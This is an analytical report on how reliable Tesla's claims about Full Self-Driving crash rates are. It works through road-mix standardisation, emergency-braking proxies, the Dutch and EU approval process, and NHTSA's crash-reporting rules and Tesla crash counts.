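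Reuters gave the result without the crash counts behind it, but they can be roughly inferred from the ratio. A drop from ten to three means that an airbag deployed in about 30% of the vehicles Tesla had counted. The average US vehicle would then go about 2.2 million miles per airbag crash, almost exactly as far as a manually driven Tesla with crash avoidance features goes per major collision. Benedetti's correction therefore removes nearly all of the constant of 3.3 and reduces the February advantage from 8.0 to 2.4, which is also FSD's advantage over manual driving in Tesla's own cars.

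This correction may be too large. Tesla's oldest cars lack crash avoidance features, and Tesla regards them as the closest match to the average car on the road. They go 855,000 miles per major collision, as Tesla defines it. If the average car really goes 2.2 million miles, these Teslas crash 2.6 times as often. Early Model S and Model X cars and their owners may be unusual, but part of the difference could come from how Tesla counts crashes. It includes crashes that trigger seat-belt tensioners as well as those that trigger airbags, and it picks up crashes that nobody reported to the police. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The federal mileage also includes lorries and buses, whose crashes enter the sample only if a passenger vehicle needed towing, and this makes the US average look slightly safer than it is.

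The difference in crash definitions clearly inflates FSD's apparent advantage, and the best available estimate of the inflation is still threefold. Koopman writes that Tesla acknowledged the difference but does not appear to have corrected for it. Waymo makes a closer comparison, setting its driverless taxis' airbag crashes against human drivers' airbag crashes in the same cities and adjusting for the types of road the taxis use.

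### New cars against old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Ten of the researchers told Reuters that this skews the comparison, because nearly all carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind spot warning since the older cars were built. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told the agency.

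Tesla's own figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Its manually driven cars with crash avoidance features go 2.6 times as far per major collision as those without. The type of road doesn't explain the difference, since both groups drove about 45% of their 2025 miles on highways. However, Koopman points out that the cars without the features are early models, not new ones with the features switched off, so the factor of 2.6 also reflects body design, tyres, brakes and the people who own ten-year-old luxury cars. Newer cars of other makes may have improved by less.

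If both corrections applied in full, Tesla's advantage over a typical new car would disappear. Dividing 8.0 by 3.3 and then by 2.6 gives 0.93, or slightly more crashes than in other new cars. This is an extreme case because both divisors may be too large. That result would also mean that manually driven Teslas crash considerably more often than other new cars, which is possible if drivers use FSD for the easier miles, but these data can't confirm it.

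### Five seconds against thirty

NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that occur up to 30 seconds after a Level 2 system was last in use. Tesla uses a five-second window, which can leave out crashes that FSD helped to cause. Koopman argues that drivers surprised by a sudden danger may need more than five seconds to respond. Tesla's comparison counts any such crash under manual driving instead of FSD, which biases the results in FSD's favor.

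The error from the five-second window is probably much smaller than the tow-away error. NHTSA found that in 82% of a set of crashes from its Autopilot investigation, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all. Braking switches Autopilot off, so it was probably still on five seconds before impact in most of these crashes. If FSD crashes follow the same pattern and Tesla missed all of the remaining 18%, FSD's total would be 18% too low, and its advantage over the US average would be 6.6 instead of 8.0. The pattern may not hold on city streets, where drivers take control more often.

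FSD would lose its lead over manually driven Teslas in the February figures only if about 1,050 collisions moved from the manual total to the FSD total, which contains just 830. That would require most crashes connected with FSD to happen between five and 30 seconds after the driver took over. A 30-second window would instead count too many crashes against FSD, such as one in a car park half a minute after the driver switched it off at the entrance.

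### Crashes that send no data

A severe crash can destroy the equipment that a car uses to alert Tesla. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it never received any data. Police would normally record such a crash, so the missing data lowers Tesla's crash rate but not the US average. Missing data affects the comparison between FSD and manual driving much less, because Tesla relies on the same equipment for both.

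NHTSA estimates that 2.6% of tow-away crashes in 2023 caused serious or worse injuries. If all of these set off an airbag, and airbags deployed in about 30% of tow-away crashes, they would make up roughly 9% of airbag crashes. Even if Tesla had received no data from any of them, its count of major collisions would have been only about a tenth too low. Poor mobile reception could add to the missing data, but nobody outside Tesla can estimate by how much.

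The problem is much more serious for deaths, because the missing crashes are the ones most likely to be fatal. Tesla's November report had no separate figures for deaths. The company said this was because its cars' automatic messages do not record whether anyone died. Koopman replied that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway, and could sample injuries and deaths from its own insurance business.

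### Tesla's reply

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but its notes address the general objection. In them, Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because both groups belong to the same fleet and use the same measuring equipment. Tesla concedes that limitations in its US average could skew it in either direction, but maintains that the average only reinforces the result from its own cars.

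The reply answers the tow-away objection and most of the age objection, but leaves Tesla with a smaller claim. In the February figures, FSD's crash rate is 0.41 times that of manual driving with crash avoidance features (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.44), a difference too large to be explained by chance. This is a 2.4-fold advantage, compared with 8.0-fold in the headline figure, and the rest of the headline advantage doesn't come from switching FSD on.

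Koopman made the same point about the launch figures, in which the advantage on highways fell from 5.9 to 1.8 when he compared FSD with manually driven Teslas. He doesn't accept 1.8 as a measure of safety either. The 6.4 billion FSD miles were spread over about 2.9 million equipped cars, an average of only about 2,200 miles per car, so heavy users may be a select group with different habits and better roads. FSD also reportedly shuts off in sun glare, which would leave the human to drive in some of the most dangerous moments. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. Tesla has since broken the comparison down by type of road for European regulators, which addresses some of these problems.

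Tesla advertises its comparison with the national average, although it prefers the comparison within its own fleet. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, chief executive Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes" and said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive". Tesla also says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Researchers told Reuters that this figure assumes Teslas on FSD would replace every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times as safe as the vehicle it replaced.

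### The senators' letter and NHTSA's position

NHTSA did not address the findings when Reuters asked about them and referred questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

On 16 June 2026 the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, raising the four objections about tow-away crashes, vehicle age, the five-second rule and lost data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Their evidence comes largely from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter does not independently confirm those findings. The senators go further than either source by suggesting that Tesla may have deliberately chosen the tow-away figures when airbag figures were available.

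The senators asked NHTSA to say by 6 July whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims, whether it had requested the underlying data, what it had concluded about the five-second rule and the lost data, and why it lets Tesla redact its crash reports. According to the letter, NHTSA had recently described its crash reporting programme as an early warning system for defects, not a means of comparing companies' safety records. The senators wrote that this "confirms the problem". They want carmakers to report miles driven, road types and operating conditions along with their crashes, and to disclose the data and methods behind any safety claims they make publicly.

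## Tesla's road-by-road data for European approval

Tesla broke down FSD's collisions and mileage by road type because it needed an exemption from European rules. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in the EU, limits what a car may do on its own initiative, and FSD goes beyond those limits. Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 lets a national authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is equally safe. Tesla's evidence for equal safety includes the event counts behind its percentages.

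Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on highways and on other roads, without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver. The other three would let it start a manoeuvre even after warning an inattentive driver, corner harder than the regulation permits, and exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

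### What RDW checked and what it kept confidential

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after assessing it for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the agency spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, made more than 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of FSD driving in Europe. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

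Tesla adds that it froze its collision data in October 2025 for an audit with RDW that lasted several months. Tesla and RDW checked whether FSD or a person had been driving, removed duplicate collisions and compared the events with vehicle records. Such checks matter because duplicates and invalid records had led Tesla to restate its Autopilot figures in 2023. But the checks can't show whether FSD miles and manual miles were equally dangerous.

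RDW describes a different comparison from the one Tesla publicises. It compared recent Teslas without FSD with FSD test vehicles that had driven in Europe, and it doesn't mention North American collisions in its explanation. When it announced the approval, RDW warned that the US and European versions of FSD are not comparable. The 1.8 million kilometres of European driving are also far too few to compare collision rates, because Tesla's manually driven cars in Europe would have only about 0.3 major collisions over that distance at the rate Tesla reports. RDW's decision must therefore have depended mainly on other evidence, such as test runs.

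RDW's public conclusion became more cautious. In April, RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary debate in June, it called FSD "at least as safe". Both statements compare FSD with other assistance systems, so neither confirms Tesla's claim that people crash less with FSD than without it. RDW did say that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, replied in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supported this.

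Outsiders can't check RDW's reasoning because the authority sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). RDW says type-approval law limits what it can disclose. It now requires Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of annually.

### Major collisions by road class

Tesla divides roads into highways and three other classes. Arterials carry through traffic with few stops or driveways, urban collectors are the important roads within a settlement, and local access roads lead only to particular addresses. The table gives Tesla's figures for North America from January to October 2025. The manual group consists of Teslas with crash avoidance features.

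| Road class | Major collisions, FSD | Million miles, FSD | Major collisions, manual | Million miles, manual | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.66) | 45% |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.45) | 69% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.59) | 50% |
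| Local access | 49 | 82 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) | 40% |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 12,668 | 24,990 | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.44) | 61% |

All the intervals lie well below 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the lower rates. The arterial result is the least precise because it depends on only 29 FSD collisions.

The overall reduction of 61% is larger than the reduction on three of the four road classes because FSD did more of its driving on highways, where manually driven Teslas have about a fifth as many major collisions per mile as on local roads. Standardisation corrects for this by applying the manual collision rate for each class to FSD's miles there:

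expected collisions = manual collisions ÷ manual miles × FSD miles

On highways, this gives 2,430 ÷ 11,409 × 1,206, or about 257.

| Road class | Manual rate per million miles | FSD miles (millions) | Expected collisions at the manual rate | Actual FSD collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 1,206 | 257 | 142 |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 201 | 92 | 29 |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 423 | 321 | 162 |
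| Local access | 0.999 | 82 | 82 | 49 |
| Total | | 1,912 | 752 | 382 |

The manual fleet would have had about 752 major collisions on FSD's mix of roads. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. Adjusting for road mix in this way raises the rate ratio from 0.39 to 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.56). If FSD had instead driven the manual fleet's mix of roads at its own collision rates, it would have had about 6,550 major collisions, 48% fewer than the manual fleet's 12,668.

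The road mix alone would have made a system with no effect look 22% safer. If the road mix was similar in Tesla's February 2026 figures, the same correction would reduce their 2.4-fold advantage to about 1.9-fold.

Minor collisions show nearly the same pattern. FSD had 1,153 of them, and the manual fleet would have had about 2,430 on the same mix of roads, so the reduction is 53%.

### What road class leaves out

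Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide data do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day, road surface or the difficulty of the situation, such as an unprotected turn or a construction zone. It describes the results as "observational associations" rather than causal estimates. These factors could explain the whole remaining gap only if they made manual miles about twice as dangerous as FSD miles within the same road class.

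Crash rates do differ that much between places. On European highways, manually driven Teslas had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.213 in North America. That is 45% lower, the same reduction Tesla reports for FSD on North American highways. Drivers, speeds and road design differ between the continents, probably more than they do between FSD and manual driving in North America. Still, roads classed as "highway" can have very different risks.

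Selective engagement would have to be extreme to account for the entire gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quarter of manual miles are five times as dangerous as the rest, and that nobody ever uses FSD in those conditions. The average manual mile would then be twice as dangerous as the average FSD mile, and a system that had no effect on safety would appear to halve the collision rate. Snow, heavy rain and crowded junctions might together produce part of this effect. Drivers seem less likely to avoid all the dangerous conditions on every class of road, especially when some of them use FSD on nearly every trip.

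Tesla's daily counts show that conditions affect highway crashes. Teslas driven manually averaged eight major highway collisions a day, with a variance of 29. If crashes occurred independently at a steady rate, the variance would be close to the average, so they must have clustered on certain days. Snowstorms and holiday traffic are likely causes. Teslas using FSD averaged fewer than one major highway collision every two days, too few to tell whether FSD drivers avoided the worst days.

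The time of year doesn't explain the gap. Matching the two groups by quarter as well as road class still gives about 753 expected collisions. But FSD looked best in winter, with a rate ratio of 0.42 in the first quarter and 0.59 in the second. That pattern could come from drivers taking over in snow or from chance.

The two groups also use different cars. Tesla's FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of its computer and cameras, while the manual group includes older cars as well. As in the comparison with the US average, newer cars and different owners could lower the FSD group's collision rate even if FSD had no effect.

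In Tesla's figures for January to October 2024, the FSD cars also had Hardware 4, but their advantage over the manual fleet was smaller than in 2025. They had 106 major collisions, where the manual fleet would have had about 158 on the same roads, a reduction of 33%. Away from highways they had 77 against an expected 96, a reduction of 20%, and the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. In 2025 the reduction away from highways was 52%. Newer hardware can't explain most of the 2025 gap unless the 2024 version of FSD increased crashes.

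The change between the two years is also some of the better evidence that the software matters. Tesla released version 13 of FSD at the end of 2024, drivers began using the system more on difficult roads, and FSD mileage rose 4.5-fold. Selective engagement could fully explain the change only if drivers had become much choosier about conditions while using FSD far more. A change in who used FSD could still have contributed. The improvement Tesla reported was also uneven. By Tesla's own tests, the fall in major collisions was clearly larger than chance only on urban collectors, and the highway rate rose by 17%, an increase that could easily be chance.

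### Emergency braking as a substitute for crashes

Major collisions are rare, so Tesla also counts activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It counted 67,434 during FSD driving in the same ten months, enough to measure differences precisely. Tesla argues that fewer activations mean fewer near misses, because AEB intervenes only when a collision is imminent.

| Road class | AEB events per million miles, FSD | AEB events per million miles, manual | Reduction in AEB events | Reduction in major collisions |
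|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30.9 | 118.6 | 73% | 45% |
| Arterial | 34.4 | 176.0 | 80% | 69% |
| Urban collector | 44.1 | 231.2 | 81% | 50% |
| Local access | 55.9 | 343.8 | 84% | 40% |

AEB events fell by more than major collisions on every class of road when FSD was compared with manual driving. Local roads had the largest fall in AEB events and the smallest fall in collisions, so the braking data don't predict where FSD prevents the most crashes. For every 1,000 AEB events on local roads, there were about three major collisions with manual driving and about 11 with FSD.

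There are several possible reasons for this. FSD can brake before AEB needs to, which is a benefit if the danger was real. But a driver who is fully in control can also trigger AEB by braking late, and removing such events prevents few crashes. AEB events also don't measure the risk of being hit from behind. And because AEB depends on the car's own cameras, an obstacle that FSD fails to recognise may not trigger AEB either, so the resulting crash would happen without an AEB event beforehand.

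The reduction in AEB events is good evidence that cars on FSD less often get into situations where their software predicts a collision ahead, but it doesn't show that crashes fall by the same proportion. Predicting collisions from AEB events on FSD's mix of roads would give a 78% reduction, but the actual reduction is 49%.

Tesla's other substitute measures are less directly related to crashes. Braking at 3 metres per second squared or more was 58% less frequent with FSD on North American highways and 81% less frequent on other roads, which shows that the system drives more smoothly. Tesla also counts less use of the horn as a sign of safety, but FSD doesn't operate the horn, and people may just honk less when they are supervising the system.

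### Lane changes and a better control group

In its lane-change study, Tesla used only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had switched on the FSD option, including for the manual lane changes. This removes the difference in hardware and much of the difference between people who choose FSD and people who don't.

The study ran from 6 October to 26 November 2025 in North America. It counted a lane change whenever the car crossed a lane marking with its indicator on.

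| | FSD, highway | Manual, highway | FSD, other roads | Manual, other roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 163.0 million | 105.9 million | 214.4 million | 393.7 million |
| Minor collisions | 8 | 528 | 34 | 1,158 |
| AEB events | 1,385 | 5,024 | 1,320 | 11,561 |

Minor collisions per lane change were 99% lower with FSD on highways (rate ratio 0.010, 95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020) and 95% lower on other roads (0.054, 0.038 to 0.076). The rate of automatic emergency braking events was 82% lower on highways and 79% lower on other roads. Tesla recorded no major collisions during FSD lane changes.

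The AEB result is more useful for judging the rest of Tesla's data. The reduction in AEB events is about as large here as in the fleet-wide comparison, even though the cars and owners here are alike. This suggests that newer hardware and different owners explain little of the fleet-wide reduction, at least if lane changes are typical.

The collision result is harder to interpret. In the fleet-wide data, AEB events fell more than collisions, but during lane changes collisions fell far more than AEB events, so the relationship between the two is inconsistent even within Tesla's own data. Drivers still choose when to use FSD, and may change lanes themselves when a gap is tight or an exit is close. FSD may also make many easy lane changes that a person wouldn't bother with, which lowers its collision rate per lane change without making a trip any safer. Tesla says its five-second rule applies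 to the main collision table but doesn't say whether it applies to this study, so a crash after a driver took over during a dangerous lane change might have counted as manual.

Lane changes also account for few of FSD's collisions. On highways, FSD had 75 minor collisions in October 2025 alone, but only eight during lane changes in the seven weeks of the study. A 99% reduction in lane-change collisions is therefore compatible with the 52% reduction in all minor highway collisions.

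Tesla could apply the same restriction to its main collision table, comparing FSD with manual driving only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners use FSD. That would answer the hardware objection and leave selective engagement as the main problem, which Tesla could reduce by matching trips on weather and time of day.

### Evidence from European roads

Before the Dutch approval, Tesla's own trained operators did nearly all FSD driving in Europe. Tesla reports that they drove about one million miles with FSD without a collision "due to FSD performance". Manually driven Teslas in Europe would average about 0.25 major collisions and 0.8 minor ones over the same distance. The operators also drove nearly two million miles manually without a collision. Neither record is long enough to show a safety benefit from FSD.

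The European data on automatic emergency braking (AEB) are also limited. AEB activated much less often with FSD than without it on highways, arterials and urban collectors. On local roads the rate was no lower, at 683 activations per million miles with FSD and 654 without, but the FSD rate is based on only 37 activations in 54,000 miles.

Tesla also drove FSD repeatedly along difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. It scored more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and other features, and counted a failure when the safety driver had to intervene. It reports no safety-critical events and pass rates above 92% for every type of encounter, but the results include 846 failures at traffic lights and 191 at stop signs. In total, there were about 2,270 failures in roughly 23,000 kilometres, or about one every ten kilometres, though a single intervention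 may have counted as several failures. Tesla deliberately chose hard routes, so this rate doesn't estimate ordinary performance, but it does show how much the system's safety depended on an attentive, trained driver. A separate part of the submission covers the attention and fatigue of drivers using FSD.

Ordinary European customers have since provided more relevant data. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's results for about 70,000 users in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium from 10 April to 24 August 2026.

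| | Collisions, FSD | Million km, FSD | Collisions, manual | Million km, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 |
| Total | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 |

Tesla advertises these totals as 4.1 times fewer crashes, but FSD again did a larger share of its driving on highways than the manual fleet did. On FSD's mix of roads, the manual fleet would have had about 40 collisions, which reduces the advantage to 3.4-fold. Because FSD had only 12 collisions, the rate ratio of 0.30 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.17 to 0.52. The true effect could be as small as the North American one, or considerably larger. Tesla's figure in July was 5.2-fold, so the estimate has already changed substantially.

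The European count probably includes more than major collisions, because its rate for manual driving is about 2.7 times the major-collision rate that Tesla reported for manual driving across Europe in 2025. The results have the same weaknesses as the North American ones, since drivers chose when to use FSD and the first users may be unusually careful or enthusiastic. But unlike the larger North American dataset, they cover the European software and European roads.

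RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Manually driven Teslas would have about four major collisions in that distance at the European average rate. Zero major collisions would be mildly encouraging, but RDW doesn't define "relevant incident".

### The European vote

EU-wide approval is still undecided. A committee of member states, the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, is due to consider it on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee held no vote at two earlier meetings, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Loupia (2026) reported in *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* that the committee set aside 25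 minutes for discussion at the second meeting, in October.

Support has grown since then. Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). On 4 December the French transport minister said France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*). France had earlier opposed the system over speeding and driver monitoring, and has asked Tesla to monitor the system's use on French roads more closely.

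Tesla changed the system to win this support. It tightened driver monitoring and now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, adds that drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h. These changes may well make the system safer, but the version before the committee now differs from the one that produced the 2025 collision data.

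Twelve EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi. If the committee rejects the proposal, those national approvals will lapse after six months. If it agrees, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that in that case EU law would also require the European Commission to start adapting the general rules, by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171.

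## Crash reports that US law requires

Most of the figures so far come from Tesla, which chooses what to publish. But NHTSA's Standing General Order requires carmakers to report serious crashes in the United States, and the agency posts the reports online every month.

### Which crashes carmakers must report

The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it and does not require drivers to report crashes. The agency counts 106 such companies and expects about 43 of them to report crashes involving partial automation in a typical year (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

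NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the rules in force since 16 June 2025. A carmaker must report a crash on a public road if partial automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if at least one of these things happened:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
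- an airbag deployed

An injury or airbag deployment in any of the vehicles involved can make a crash reportable. If a Tesla on FSD hits another car and only the other car's airbag goes off, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but would not count it as a major collision in its own figures. NHTSA also considers an automated car involved if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to a collision between others, even if the car itself touched nothing.

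The definition of "engaged" covers a driver's attempt to switch the system on even if the system didn't turn on, so a report doesn't establish that the system was driving at the moment of impact. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes that the company had reported as "verified engaged" although a remote human operator was driving.

Carmakers have five calendar days to report a crash after they receive notice of it. Notice can come from the car's own data, a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and an unverified allegation is enough. If a carmaker later learns new information about certain details, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month, but it doesn't have to seek out that information. Late or untruthful reports can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

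### The amendments and the 2026 extension

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the main change for companies with automated driving systems was that they had five days instead of one to report crashes in which an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing but nobody went to hospital. The amendment also added a definition of "engaged".

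The 2025 amendment made larger changes for partial automation, which NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain.

| Crash with partial automation engaged | Deadline before 16 June 2025 | Deadline since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Airbag deployment only | Five days | Five days |
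| Tow-away only | Five days | No report required |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It kept the tow-away trigger for automated driving systems, which it oversees more closely because they perform the whole driving task. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, objected to the loss of tow-away reports for partial automation. Its *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) also criticises the amendment for doing nothing about companies that "drastically underreported crashes".

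Because tow-away reports ended, the total number of reports before June 2025 covers a broader category of crash than the total afterward. Comparing the two totals will therefore underestimate any increase.

The 2025 order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect the crash reports. It received a three-year approval in March 2023. In May 2026 it applied for another three years, after receiving 14 public comments and deciding to keep the order unchanged. Tesla continued to report, and Motorhead's counts include crashes up to September 2026.

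In its application, NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and not a source of "comparison scorecards", a description the senators later criticised. The agency wants enough detail about each crash to decide whether to investigate. It can then ask the carmaker for mileage and anything else it needs.

### The counts by maker, severity and road type

Most of the partial-automation crashes reported to NHTSA involve Teslas. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) combined NHTSA's current file with its archive, kept only the latest version of each report, and counted 3,763 Tesla crashes, about 85% of the total. All other carmakers together had roughly 660. By September 2026, Tesla's count was nearly 4,000, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026).

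Electrek also compared the first half of each year.

| January to June | Tesla crashes reported | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 180 | |
| 2023 | 261 | +45% |
| 2024 | 269 | +3% |
| 2025 | 476 | +77% |
| 2026 | 826 | +74% |

The figure for 2026 is probably too low. Electrek reported May as the record month, with 207 crashes, but later data put June at 209, so Electrek's count must have been missing some June reports. Tow-aways also stopped triggering reports for partial automation in June 2025, between the two most recent periods, although Electrek still lists them as a trigger.

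The monthly number has continued to rise. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla crashes for July. If Tesla still accounts for 85% of the total, the whole industry would file about 3,300 reports a year at that pace, not far below the 3,704 that NHTSA expects.

The file contains little about severity. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people, but Tesla lists the severity of most of its crashes as "Unknown". Tesla may not know how severe they were. NHTSA explains that a carmaker with a data connection to its cars may learn immediately that an airbag deployed, but not whether anyone was hurt.

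The most recent figures by road type are Motorhead's counts of Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed. From January to September 2026, there were 536 on highways and freeways and 414 on other roads.

### Why the counts are not crash rates

The reports include neither mileage nor fleet size. Lambert concedes that Tesla probably has more assisted mileage than any other carmaker, so it would have more crashes even if its systems were no more dangerous.

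The companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. Tesla's cars alert it automatically, while other carmakers may depend on an owner to contact them and mention that the system was on. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other learns of 15, the first will appear six times as dangerous in the federal data. NHTSA warns of this bias and says that nobody should assume the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

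The maker of a connected car may not learn of a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford received data from its cars for internal evaluation, but had not designed the system to transmit crash data. Ford learned of one crash from social media two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted the company after a month.

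Severity comparisons between carmakers are unreliable for the same reason. A company that depends on complaints and news stories is more likely to hear about a death than about an airbag deployment in which no one was hurt. Its reported crashes will therefore look more severe than those of a company that receives automatic alerts.

The federal crash data are more useful for tracking one carmaker over time, because a company that learns of crashes in the same way every year will miss roughly the same proportion of them. Calculating a crash rate still requires data on miles driven.

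### Whether Tesla's crashes rose faster than its mileage

Motorhead reports that Tesla's airbag crashes in January to September 2026 were 160% higher on highways and 186% higher on other roads than in the same months of 2025, and argues that FSD has become less safe. Airbag crashes suit this comparison because the 2025 amendment did not change airbag deployment as a trigger for reporting. The percentages imply the following counts for 2025.

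| Airbag crashes, January to September | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | about 206 | 536 | 2.60-fold |
| Other roads | about 145 | 414 | 2.86-fold |
| Total | about 351 | 950 | 2.71-fold |

Chance can't explain the increase, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall growth is 2.4-fold to 3.1-fold. But the crash rate rose only if crashes grew faster than mileage.

The shift towards non-highway driving, from 36% to 42% of FSD miles, also matters here. If total mileage grew by a factor *G*, highway mileage grew by *G* × 58/64 and other mileage by *G* × 42/36. The crash rates stayed the same at these values:

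highways: *G* = 2.60 × 64/58 ≈ 2.9

other roads: *G* = 2.86 × 36/42 ≈ 2.5

Crashes per mile increased on both kinds of road if FSD mileage grew less than 2.5-fold, and decreased on both if it grew more than 2.9-fold. If growth was between those values, crashes per mile increased on highways and decreased on other roads, although Motorhead emphasizes city driving. These thresholds are approximate because Tesla's reports may not cover exactly the same months as the crash counts.

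Growth of that size is possible. Tesla's cumulative FSD total rose from 6.4 billion miles in November 2025 to 8.2 billion in February 2026, or about 600 million miles a month. Its February report gave 4.4 billion miles for North America, apparently for one year, which is about 370 million a month. FSD mileage that winter was thus about 1.6 times the previous year's average. Mileage would have had to average about one billion miles a month from January to September 2026 to match a 2.7-fold increase in crashes, or somewhat less if mileage in early 2025 was below that year's average. In Tesla's newer cars, FSD mileage grew 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2025.

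The federal file also combines Autopilot and FSD. In Tesla's own 2025 data, FSD had about a third as many major collisions per mile on highways as on other roads. But if all 950 airbag crashes in the federal file had involved FSD, and its miles were split between highways and other roads as they were in 2026, its crash rate would be almost the same on both. Many of the highway crashes may have involved Autopilot, or the two sources may define highways differently. In either case, dividing the federal counts by FSD's mileage doesn't give FSD's crash rate.

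Autopilot also complicates the trend. New cars have lacked Autosteer since January 2026, so some owners will have switched from using Autopilot on highways to using FSD everywhere. The combined crash rate could then rise simply because the systems were handling harder roads. But calculating the rate from FSD miles alone could hide a real deterioration, because FSD's mileage would have grown faster than the combined mileage.

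The same method would have favoured Tesla a year earlier. Its reported crashes rose by 77% between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, while FSD mileage in its newer cars grew far more. Neither that comparison nor the 2026 one shows how the crash rate changed, because both leave out miles driven on Autopilot or in older cars. Motorhead's counts show a large increase in the number of serious crashes, but the risk per mile could have risen or fallen.

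### Late reports and redacted narratives

Tesla's reporting may also have changed. NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that the company had reported crashes "several months or more" after they happened, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The deadline at the time was one or five days. Tesla blamed a data collection problem and said it had fixed it. If the fix also helped Tesla find crashes it would otherwise have missed, some of the increase since then comes from better reporting. Electrek described the inquiry as still open in 2026.

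A single report filed 90 days late could bring a fine of about $2.5 million at the maximum daily rate. Late reports also make recent months look safer than they were. Electrek found that one update of the file raised the count for May 2026 from 68 crashes to 207. Much of that increase was probably not due to lateness, because NHTSA's earlier version of the file ended on 15 May. Still, a drop in the latest month or two is unreliable until later updates confirm it.

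Tesla also withholds from the public most of the information that would explain its crashes. NHTSA lets carmakers claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Tesla claims it for all three on virtually every report. Electrek found that Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none.

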